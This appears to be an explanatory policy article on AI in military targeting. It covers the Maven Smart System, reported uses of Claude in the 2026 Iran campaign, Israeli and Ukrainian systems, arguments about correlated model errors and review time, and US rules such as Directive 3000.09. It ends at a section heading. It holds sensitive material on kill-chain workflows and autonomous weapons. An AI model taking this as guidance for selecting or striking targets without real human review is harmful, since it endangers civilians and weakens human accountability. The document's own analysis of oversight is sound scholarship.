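# Governance requirements for military AI, and why they grow with software's role in targeting

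## How is AI used to choose military targets?

Military targeting is the process by which an armed force decides what to attack and with which weapon, then assesses whether the attack worked. People used to do nearly all of this by hand. Analysts studied photographs and intercepted messages, planners kept lists of sites, and commanders approved strikes from those lists. Since the late 2010s, several armed forces have used artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. AI is software that performs tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or summarising a report.

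The United States has published the most about its systems. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to bring AI to US forces, at first mainly to search drone video, because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The project produced the Maven Smart System (usually just "Maven"), now the US military's main software platform for combining intelligence and managing targets. The most complete public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It draws on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents.

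### One target, from detection to damage assessment

A military finds, checks, approves, strikes and assesses a target in a series of steps called the targeting cycle. For a single urgent target, these steps are usually called the kill chain. In an invented example, a truck carrying anti-ship missiles is parked beside a warehouse on the edge of a port town. The human roles below come from the account of American planning in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), and CSIS describes most of the software functions.

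The targeting cycle starts when a commander asks for options, such as ways to keep a shipping lane open. Intelligence staff then build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.

Then a drone films the port. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box on an analyst's screen around a shape that resembles a missile launcher, and the analyst accepts or rejects the label. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the detections already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

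Before an object marked on the screen becomes a target, someone has to establish what it is, whether it belongs to the enemy, and what is next to it. To help with this, the platform combines drone footage with radar returns, intercepted signals and older reports on a map. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before such tools, 97 percent of the effort went into gathering data and 3 percent into analysing it. The software now does much of the gathering, but it cannot guarantee that old records are still accurate. If the database lists a warehouse as an army depot, the map will show it as one even if the building's use has changed. An outdated entry of this kind preceded the US strike on a school in Minab,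 Iran, in February 2026.

By this point the truck is one candidate among perhaps thousands. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank them by strategic importance. The launcher rises to the top because the commander cares about ships. A person chose that criterion, and Pentagon policy still requires a person to select the target.

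Next, a recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A specialist called a weaponeer chooses the munition; a smaller warhead may spare nearby buildings. A military lawyer then advises the commander on the consequences of the strike. Software may assist with this step too. According to The Decoder's summary, The Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Palantir's list of Maven's baseline capabilities, which CSIS reviewed, includes nothing that specific, but the list is not exhaustive.

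Once the commander approves the strike, a user can send the order from the same screen. Stanley has said that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections by hand from one to the next. An aircrew or a missile unit carries out the strike. A drone feed then shows the result, software goes through the damage reports, and an analyst judges whether the launcher is wrecked and whether anyone else was hurt. If the launcher survived, it goes back on the list. According to Klare, the system can produce a new list within minutes.

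A person appears at every step of this story. At most of them, though, that person is judging something that software has prepared.

### Five kinds of software

In the example, "AI" refers to three techniques that fail in different ways. Image recognition learns from many labelled pictures to label new ones, so it can mistake a water tanker for a launcher. Data fusion combines records from many sources, and it may join records about two different trucks or attach a new photograph to an outdated description. Target ranking sorts candidates by criteria that people have set. It can work as designed and still put the wrong candidate first if the criteria are poor or the records it uses are false.

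Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from very broad collections of text and code. In Maven they answer questions in ordinary language, summarise intelligence reports, look for patterns across thousands of image detections and draft possible courses of action. They can also write fluent sentences that are untrue, and these errors are harder to spot than image-detection errors, such as a yellow box around the wrong truck.

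All four are decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person formally decides. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". A drone that circled the port, recognised the launcher and dived on it without human approval would qualify, even if its recognition software were identical to the software that drew the yellow box. The exact boundary is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover the software that commands weapons, because the choice of target is moving to that software.

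### What the law asks of the commander

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever tools a force uses. The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The launcher is a military objective, but the warehouse is one only if the enemy is using it for military purposes. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the commander anticipates, so the number of people working in the warehouse matters even when the launcher is a lawful target. Precaution requires the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, for instance by waiting until the night shift has gone home, and to call off the strike if the truck turns out not to be a launcher. These duties fall on people, and *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow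 the law when using AI*, by CNN's Lyngaas, explains that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

### How far use has gone

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Every US combatant command uses it, and an October 2026 licence opened it to the entire Marine Corps, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. But the user count is a poor measure of how many people choose targets with Maven. Most users may never work on a target list, since the platform is spreading into logistics, readiness and budgeting, and the Marines have moved their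 routine situation reports onto it.

The Pentagon had 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. A use case is any specific scenario in which the department uses AI. The ones the auditors examined included automatic target recognition, but the total does not show how many concern targeting.

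The most quoted figures come from the war against Iran. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli attacks. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first 96. According to a White House accounting of 8 April, they struck more than 13,000 over 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Reports often describe the total as 13,000 strikes, but one target can be hit by several weapons. The average was about 340 targets a day, close to the rate on the second, third and fourth days. The rate was higher on the first day, for which planners could prepare in advance.

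CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what the United States could manage before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) compares it with the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq and finds that the tempo more than doubled. The two figures differ widely, and neither comparison separates the effect of software from the supply of aircraft and missiles or the time available for planning.

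Evidence about labour is somewhat better. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Tech Brew applied the comparison to Iran, although it comes from an exercise. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the software, claims a larger saving. According to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, he says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If his figures are right, planning time fell from about four working hours per strike to about 14 seconds. They don't show whether other people still check each target afterwards, or how long that takes.

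During the campaign, classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*). Peak daily use in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, rose 4,425 percent, to around 20 billion at one point. Use of language models therefore grew far faster than use of the platform as a whole. The spokesperson declined to give examples of what the models had produced in the Iran war.

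These figures all measure volume, not how many of the 13,000 targets were correctly identified or what striking them achieved. In late November the war was still unresolved and Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

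### What Claude did inside Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. Claude supplied Maven's language functions during the Iran campaign. The Pentagon said in October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over permitted uses. According to Sankar, models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia now supply those functions.

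Accounts of Claude's part differ. In The News' version of a Washington Post report, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), the Post's sources said that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, provided real-time targeting and target prioritisation. This description does not specify which component did what. CNN's sources said more directly that AI tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the system similarly said that officials fed imagery data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets, and often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

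A source who knew Claude's military functions told CBS News that its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting. Defense One argues that Claude was an add-on that helped other modules work together and did not recommend targets. It also points out that much of Maven is older than any language model.

Officials do not deny that AI was involved. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, has praised tools that sift vast amounts of data in seconds. But officials reject the idea that the software decides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions," which is compatible with every account above. The disagreement is over whether Claude proposed targets or only described them, and it may be narrower than it sounds. A model that reads several hundred reports and writes a one-page brief about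 six sites has in practice brought those six to the commander's attention, even if another module computed the ranking.

### Israel and Ukraine

Israel used AI for targeting on a large scale in Gaza before the United States did so in Iran. Its systems include Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender, which marks individual people. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) lists satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage among the systems' inputs. A former Israeli chief of staff said that one of the country's systems could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with a previous norm of about 50 a year.

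In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Ukraine coordinates its drones through Delta, battlefield software that began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine, but a strike by one small piloted drone still typically takes three to six people. In the paper's assessment, no one has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, and Russia has come closest with its V2U, but the paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

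### Six safeguards

Critics, lawmakers and the Pentagon, in its own policies, call for various protections around such systems. The example of the launcher beside the warehouse can illustrate the six that matter most here.

- Auditability means that someone other than the user can later establish what the system received, produced and led people to do, from the drone image and the label in the yellow box to the commander's approval.
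- Data provenance is the recorded origin, age and handling of a piece of data or of a model, such as who listed the warehouse as an army depot and when anyone last checked.
- Human accountability means that an identifiable person, here the commander, had the authority, information and time to decide on the strike and can be made to answer for it.
- Red-teaming assigns a group to make the system fail before an enemy or an accident does, for instance by parking a lorry loaded with drainpipes in the port to see whether the software calls it a launcher.
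- A fallback mode is a prepared way of continuing, slowing or stopping when the system is wrong, degraded or unavailable, so that staff who lose the data feed know whether to verify the truck by hand or hold fire.
- A use constraint is a limit that law, command, contract or the software itself sets on what the system may do, such as a rule that it may propose the launcher as a target but may never release the missile.

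## Why would a larger role for software call for more oversight?

Commanders needed sound intelligence, clear records and someone to answer for a bad strike long before they had AI, so the claim that these safeguards matter more as software takes on more of the work needs its own argument. Several arguments support it, some with much better evidence than others. They face the serious objection that if software makes fewer mistakes than people do, extra checks may lead to more deaths.

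### Fewer places to catch a mistake

When people did most of the targeting work, many of them handled each record. An analyst copying the coordinates of the port-town warehouse might notice delivery vans outside the supposed army depot. Software that joins these steps removes that chance to notice. In the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, describes targeting software as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws.

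Suppose, for illustration, that detection, data fusion, ranking and summarising are each right 97 percent of the time, and that an error at any stage makes the final output wrong. The chance that all four are right is 0.97⁴, or about 0.885, so 11 or 12 of every 100 outputs would be wrong. If a person checked each stage and caught half of its errors, about 6 would be wrong.

People who moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems must sometimes have made errors, and public figures do not show whether they caught more mistakes than they made. The best-documented loss of a check was also a human decision. *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (2026), an opinion piece in The Progressive, cites a Washington Post investigation in recounting that Israel normally required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a target. At the start of the Gaza war, it cut this to one, and at times it asked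 only for confirmation that the target was male. But software that proposes targets faster than informants can confirm them gives a force a strong reason to drop such a rule.

The strike on the school in Minab fits the same pattern, as far as the facts are known. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment which found that intelligence maps did not show the building had become a school, and that the building was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) think it increasingly certain that Claude, working inside Maven, identified the school as a target. Klare considers AI's role unclear, and the Pentagon has not released its findings. On either account, the error came from outdated maps and nobody corrected it before the strike.

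### What the commander never sees

A reviewer can reject a bad target on a list but cannot consider an option that the software left off. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, calls this the "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees. Daitzman makes a similar point about evidence in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*. If software has summarised the wrong report or played down a doubt, a person still formally approves the target but cannot test the account of the evidence behind it.

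The War on the Rocks article, making a different point, describes an enemy commander who has been firmly identified in a compound and could lawfully be struck. He is also in secret ceasefire talks, which his death would almost certainly end. If a brief covered his rank, his location and the expected civilian harm but left out the talks, its reader would weigh the strike carefully without considering whether killing him was worth ending them.

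Software filtering can also draw attention to something people have missed. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria, most surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, identifies the occupants as three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

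The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it alerted a commander to it in the middle of a raid, when almost anything approaching would look like a threat. The case shows that what software brings to a commander's attention can greatly affect the outcome, even when a person makes the decision to fire. It does not show that such alerts do more harm than good, since the same alert might have saved American soldiers if the car had carried fighters. To see the software's influence, someone would have to sample what it discarded or search part of the same footage without its help, because a more careful review of the finished list would not reveal it.

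### Less time for each decision

One person working nonstop for 24 hours to review 1,000 strikes would have about 86 seconds for each. War on the Rocks uses this figure for the opening of the Iran campaign, but it is a poor description of a real headquarters, where reviewers work in parallel and planners can study many first-day targets weeks ahead. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each target would get about 14 minutes. Giving every target a full hour would take 42 reviewers at any moment, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts.

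Those staffing numbers matter because one advertised benefit of the software is that it needs fewer people. If the 20-person cell from the Army's exercises worked in 12-hour shifts and had to handle 1,000 targets a day, ten people would be on duty at any time, and each target would again get about 14 minutes of labour, this time for everything from identification to legal advice. A cell of 2,000 working the same shifts could spend 24 hours of labour on each. This is only an illustration, because the exercises did not involve that many targets, but any force that uses such software faces the same trade-off. It can use the time saved to handle more targets, reduce its staff or examine each target for longer, but time used for one of these is not available for the others.

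Fourteen minutes of review may be plenty for a lone radar in a desert but far too little for a warehouse beside a town. Reviewers may not even use all the time they have. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases of officers spending as little as 20 seconds before approving a system's outputs, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, may be part of the reason. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tests for this bias among West Point cadets.

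Küsters and Conradie argue that urgency did not rule out review in the school strike or the documented errors in Gaza. They propose a minimum review period before anyone could act on a recommendation. There is also a legal reason to take this proposal seriously. What counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances, including time pressure, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot create that pressure through its own choice of method and then use it as an excuse.

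The length of any minimum time for a human decision affects which mistakes a person can catch. The American policy group ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for time-critical defence. That is long enough for an operator to abort an obvious mistake, but too short to establish that a building has become a school.

### One fault, many targets

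Two analysts looking at different photographs will usually make different mistakes. Software applies the same learned rule to every photograph, so if the rule is wrong for one type of building, the software will repeat the mistake wherever that type of building appears.

A hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes has an average error rate of 1 percent (all figures here are invented). If each strike has an independent 1 percent chance of error, the campaign will produce about ten mistakes, and only rarely fewer than four or more than sixteen. But if the software identifies 100 of the targets as depots using a single rule, and there is a one in ten chance that the rule is false, then nothing goes wrong in nine campaigns out of ten, and in the tenth the force strikes 100 wrong buildings. The long-run average is still ten mistakes per campaign, but a commander who had seen only the good campaigns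 would have good reason to trust the system.

The killing of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 involved two sorts of error. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that Russian drones beyond their operators' control flew towards fuel canisters near a petrol station because their training data had led them to treat such canisters as targets. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter. The navigation error affected one drone, but the targeting error affects every drone with the same training, wherever civilians store fuel.

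A fault of this kind can show up across a whole theatre of war. ARI explains that learned systems do well on inputs that resemble their training data and unpredictably worse on others. Its example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany. The detection accuracy of early Maven models was below 30 percent in new terrain, according to Shabibi's investigation, as quoted in Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*.

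Having a second model check the first works only if the two tend to fail on different cases, and research on language models gives reason to doubt that they do. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Here ρ was about 0.68, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they got 67.6 percent of the questions right, no better than one copy working alone.

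Buying models from different companies may help less than one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. By the same formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can fail together simply because some questions are hard, without having copied each other's faults. The cause hardly matters to a commander, though, because the second model would still miss what the first one missed. A bigger limitation is that these experiments used forecasting questions, and image-recognition models used to identify trucks may be more or less independent than the models tested.

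The theory behind this work also explains why a force might adopt a single system anyway. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. It is sensible for each headquarters to switch to the most accurate software, but when they all do, the force loses the variety of judgements that exposed mistakes.

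Shared faults are, however, easier to find and fix than scattered ones. In the invented campaign, suppose inspectors check 20 random strikes against fresh evidence. If the depot rule is false, they have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100 wrong buildings, and they can then halt strikes on all depots. With ten scattered errors, the same inspection would have only about an 18 percent chance of finding one, and correcting it would not fix the other nine. The inspectors' evidence must not come from the database that misled the software, because checking strikes against that database would reveal no errors.

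### Reasons that nobody can retrace

After the mistaken American strike in Kabul in August 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. War on the Rocks argues that armed forces improve through such reviews, and that they cannot learn this way when nobody can trace how a system arrived at the targets it proposed.

Engineers often can't trace why a learned model produced a given output from a given input. ARI contrasts learned models with older automated air defences such as Aegis and Patriot, which follow rules that engineers wrote. Those air defences have had tragic accidents, but engineers could trace afterwards how the inputs led to the outputs. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing that small changes in input can produce very different outputs and that complex systems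 can make a recommendation hard to reconstruct.

Some of the opacity is avoidable. Human Rights Watch lists classified information, trade secrets and missing documentation among its causes, along with technical ones. A military force cannot easily explain how a neural network produced an output, but it can keep a record of the image, the output and the name of the person who gave approval.

Updates make reconstruction harder still, because the software that investigators examine may differ from the software that proposed the target. They also make old test results less reliable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes research showing that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Two versions of a recogniser might each label 990 of 1,000 test images correctly but share none of their ten errors, so an update could change the result on 20 images without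 changing the score. When the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from other companies, the change was much larger than an ordinary update, and a good record for the old model is little evidence about the new ones.

This argument rests more on reasoning than on cases, since nobody has publicly traced a mistaken strike to a software update. It is unclear whether anyone would notice if an update did cause one. Government auditors surveyed ten officials responsible for military AI projects, and three did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

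### Could more checks cost lives?

People also kill civilians by mistake when no AI is involved. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. If software identifies targets better than tired analysts do, using it could prevent many deaths, and slowing its use could cause some. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, complained that the debate had focused on making AI less indiscriminate and neglected how AI could protect civilians. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites a legal version of this argument, that the duty to take constant care of civilians includes trying to use AI to inform those who plan attacks.

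The Minab strike can also support this side of the argument. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the neighbouring naval compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis described in Military Times. Software that compares old and new images might have flagged the change. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a personal newsletter, benvanroo reasonably complains that everyone asked whether AI had caused the strike and nobody asked whether AI could prevent the next one.

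But the number of mistakes in a campaign depends on the number of strikes as well as the error rate per strike. The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Strikes | Error rate | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People without the software | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| People with the software, striking more | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| People without the software, striking as much | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
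| Rate at which 1,000 strikes cause no more mistakes than the original 100 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 4 |

Each strike is a quarter as likely to be a mistake with the software, but the total number of mistakes still rises from 4 to 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the force would have done without the software. If it would have struck all 1,000 targets anyway, perhaps over several months, the software prevented 30 mistakes. If it struck 900 of them only because the software made it possible, the software added six. Supporters of AI targeting tend to assume the first case, and critics the second. The answer probably varies from war to war, and it would also change if the extra strikes ended the war sooner.

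Better identification also prevents only part of the harm. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* distinguishes misidentification from attacks on genuine military targets that a force knows will probably kill civilians. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 strikes cause ten incidents of civilian harm, half of them through misidentification. Perfect identification would still leave five incidents, and ten times as many strikes would raise that number to 50.

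An additional check would lead to deaths only if delay is dangerous, or if the reviewer does more harm by blocking good recommendations than good by catching bad ones. Küsters and Conradie give the example of a car's emergency brake, which is useless if it waits for someone to approve it. Defence against incoming missiles is similar. Suppose a reviewer who sees 1,000 recommendations catches six of the ten wrong ones but also blocks 20 that were right. Those 20 errors could be catastrophic if the targets are missiles in flight. Parked launchers can usually just be checked again, although one that fires in the meantime can kill people too. The objection that extra checks lead to deaths is strong for defensive systems and fleeting threats, but much weaker for buildings that have stood in the same place for years.

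The effect of AI targeting in practice is harder to establish. Küsters and Conradie find no evidence that it is reducing civilian casualties. Shabibi looked at Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's models in December 2017. Over the next two years the number of civilians killed rose to at least 79, according to figures that Bureau of AI quotes. However, strikes also became more frequent, and in 2017 the Pentagon had lowered the threshold for drone strikes and required less certainty about civilian casualties, as Oladipo (2026) recounts in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. The Somali figures do not support the claim that Maven reduced harm, but they cannot show that it caused the increase either.

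According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in the Iran campaign, so there are few strikes without it to compare them with. Laboratory scores can't replace that comparison. Khlaaf told PBS that the US Air Force once believed a targeting model was 90 percent accurate and turned out to be wrong.

To learn whether a larger role for software calls for more oversight, a military would need to record for each strike which software it used, what kind of target it attacked, how urgent the attack was, which rules applied, whether the target was what the attackers believed, and whom the strike harmed. It could then compare similar strikes under the same rules, with and without the software. To measure the value of an extra check, it could take recommendations that had already passed every legally required review, send a random half to one more reviewer, and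 record the errors caught, the valid targets lost and the harm from delay. It would be safer to start with exercises and past strikes whose outcomes are known.

The Pentagon does not appear to be close to this. At the same hearing, Steven Feldstein asked how far it was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Military Times also reports that funding had ended for a Pentagon platform for managing data on civilian harm, and that the law requiring annual civilian-casualty reports does not specifically require them to include whether AI contributed.

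Militaries can add oversight without having more people read every file. War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a permanent red team that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, which could improve review without slowing it. This is promising if the red team works from different evidence. If it uses the same database and a similar model, the results on correlated errors suggest that it will often approve mistaken recommendations.

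### Volume, autonomy and opacity

A larger role for software can mean more targets per day, fewer human decisions after launch, or outputs that are harder to explain. Each of these changes calls for different safeguards.

As software increases the number of targeting decisions, a force needs more reviewer-hours. Otherwise, each decision gets less time and human accountability becomes a formality. The force also needs more inspection of completed strikes, and it needs to check more often how old its shared records are, because one outdated database can now cause errors in hundreds of attacks. The fallback mode has to include a way to suspend a whole class of targets at once.

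Greater autonomy makes testing in realistic conditions and limits on use more important. ARI points out that autonomy is most valuable when an enemy has jammed communications, which is also when nobody can recall the weapon. Commanders therefore have to decide before launch where the weapon may go, how long it may operate and what it may attack, and engineers have to build in a safe way for it to abort.

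Audit records and red-teaming are more valuable when people cannot see how a system works. Engineers who cannot find a fault by reading the system's rules must look for it by trying to make the system fail, and they must repeat those tests after significant updates. Investigators also need a record of which version was running.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode has a lot of autonomy but fairly transparent software, so its main safeguard can be strict limits on when and where it may fire. A language model that writes intelligence briefs in Maven cannot fire anything, but it may still produce thousands of summaries a day by a process nobody can fully explain. It needs logs, regular checks of its summaries against the original reports, and reviewers who have time to read them. A rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

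## Which rules apply today, and are they followed?

The law of armed conflict binds commanders whatever software they use. The American rules written specifically for military AI are mostly orders from a president or defense secretary to their own staff, and a successor can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. The most demanding order covers weapons but not most of the software that determines which targets a commander sees.

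### Five principles for all military AI

In February 2020 the defense secretary adopted five ethical principles for the Pentagon's AI:

- Responsible: personnel exercise judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its data sources, methods and documentation are open to audit.
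- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and staff test it within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

The principles apply both to the software that draws a yellow box around a missile truck and to a missile that finds the truck by itself. But they set no thresholds. For example, the principle of traceability doesn't specify how often officials should recheck the record of a warehouse.

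The Pentagon later tried to fill in the detail with a 2021 memorandum that added six "tenets" on matters such as oversight and testing. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks for particular offices, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told NPR in an interview carried by KJZZ that they are in a memo, "not a department instruction". She said the Pentagon has signalled that its staff should implement them.

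### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

Weapons are subject to stricter rules. The latest public version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes the five principles part of weapons policy and adds procedures that named officials must follow.

The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, although officials sometimes describe it as guaranteeing this. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Much of the directive explains how to get approval for weapons that attack without any further human decision. Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but American diplomats described that phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on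 where and how a force uses the weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check its design. They must verify, for instance, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its operator intended, or else stop or ask for more instructions. They also need to see a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

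The second approval comes before the weapon enters service. By then testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. If engineers substantially change the algorithms, or commanders want to use the weapon against very different targets, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

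Many weapons don't need these senior reviews. The exceptions include:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for any other weapon.

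Much therefore depends on what it means for a person to have "selected" a target. An operator may select a group, and Just Security discusses how tightly defined that group must be. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so an operator cannot send a semi-autonomous drone to attack any tank of that model it finds. Just Security gives the harder example of a drone swarm launched at a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the directive does not make clear whether a person has selected the ones they hit.

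The directive binds the whole Pentagon, but outsiders have little way to check compliance. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through its review process, so the public cannot tell whether the reviews have ever stopped a weapon.

A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would write the reviews into law. It would also create a central record of failures and near misses and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The corresponding House bill is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

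### A strategy built around speed

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three coordinated memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for defence contractors. The most important for targeting software is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

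The strategy calls for the Pentagon to put new AI models into use within 30 days of their public release. It also allows waivers of requirements that are not in a statute. Read literally, this provision could cover the 2020 principles and the weapon reviews in Directive 3000.09, since neither is a statute. A waiver could not release anyone from the law of armed conflict.

The strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "Responsible AI". The term had meant designing and using AI in line with the ethical principles so that people could trust it. According to the GAO, it now also means using models that are free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If a developer's terms prohibit using its model to choose targets, an official who could once have regarded that limit as a safeguard now has a reason not to use the model.

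The 2020 principles are still in force, however. The 2022 plan, part of the earlier policy, also aimed to speed up adoption, on the theory that soldiers would use AI sooner if they had good reason to trust it.

### A targeting doctrine that the public cannot read

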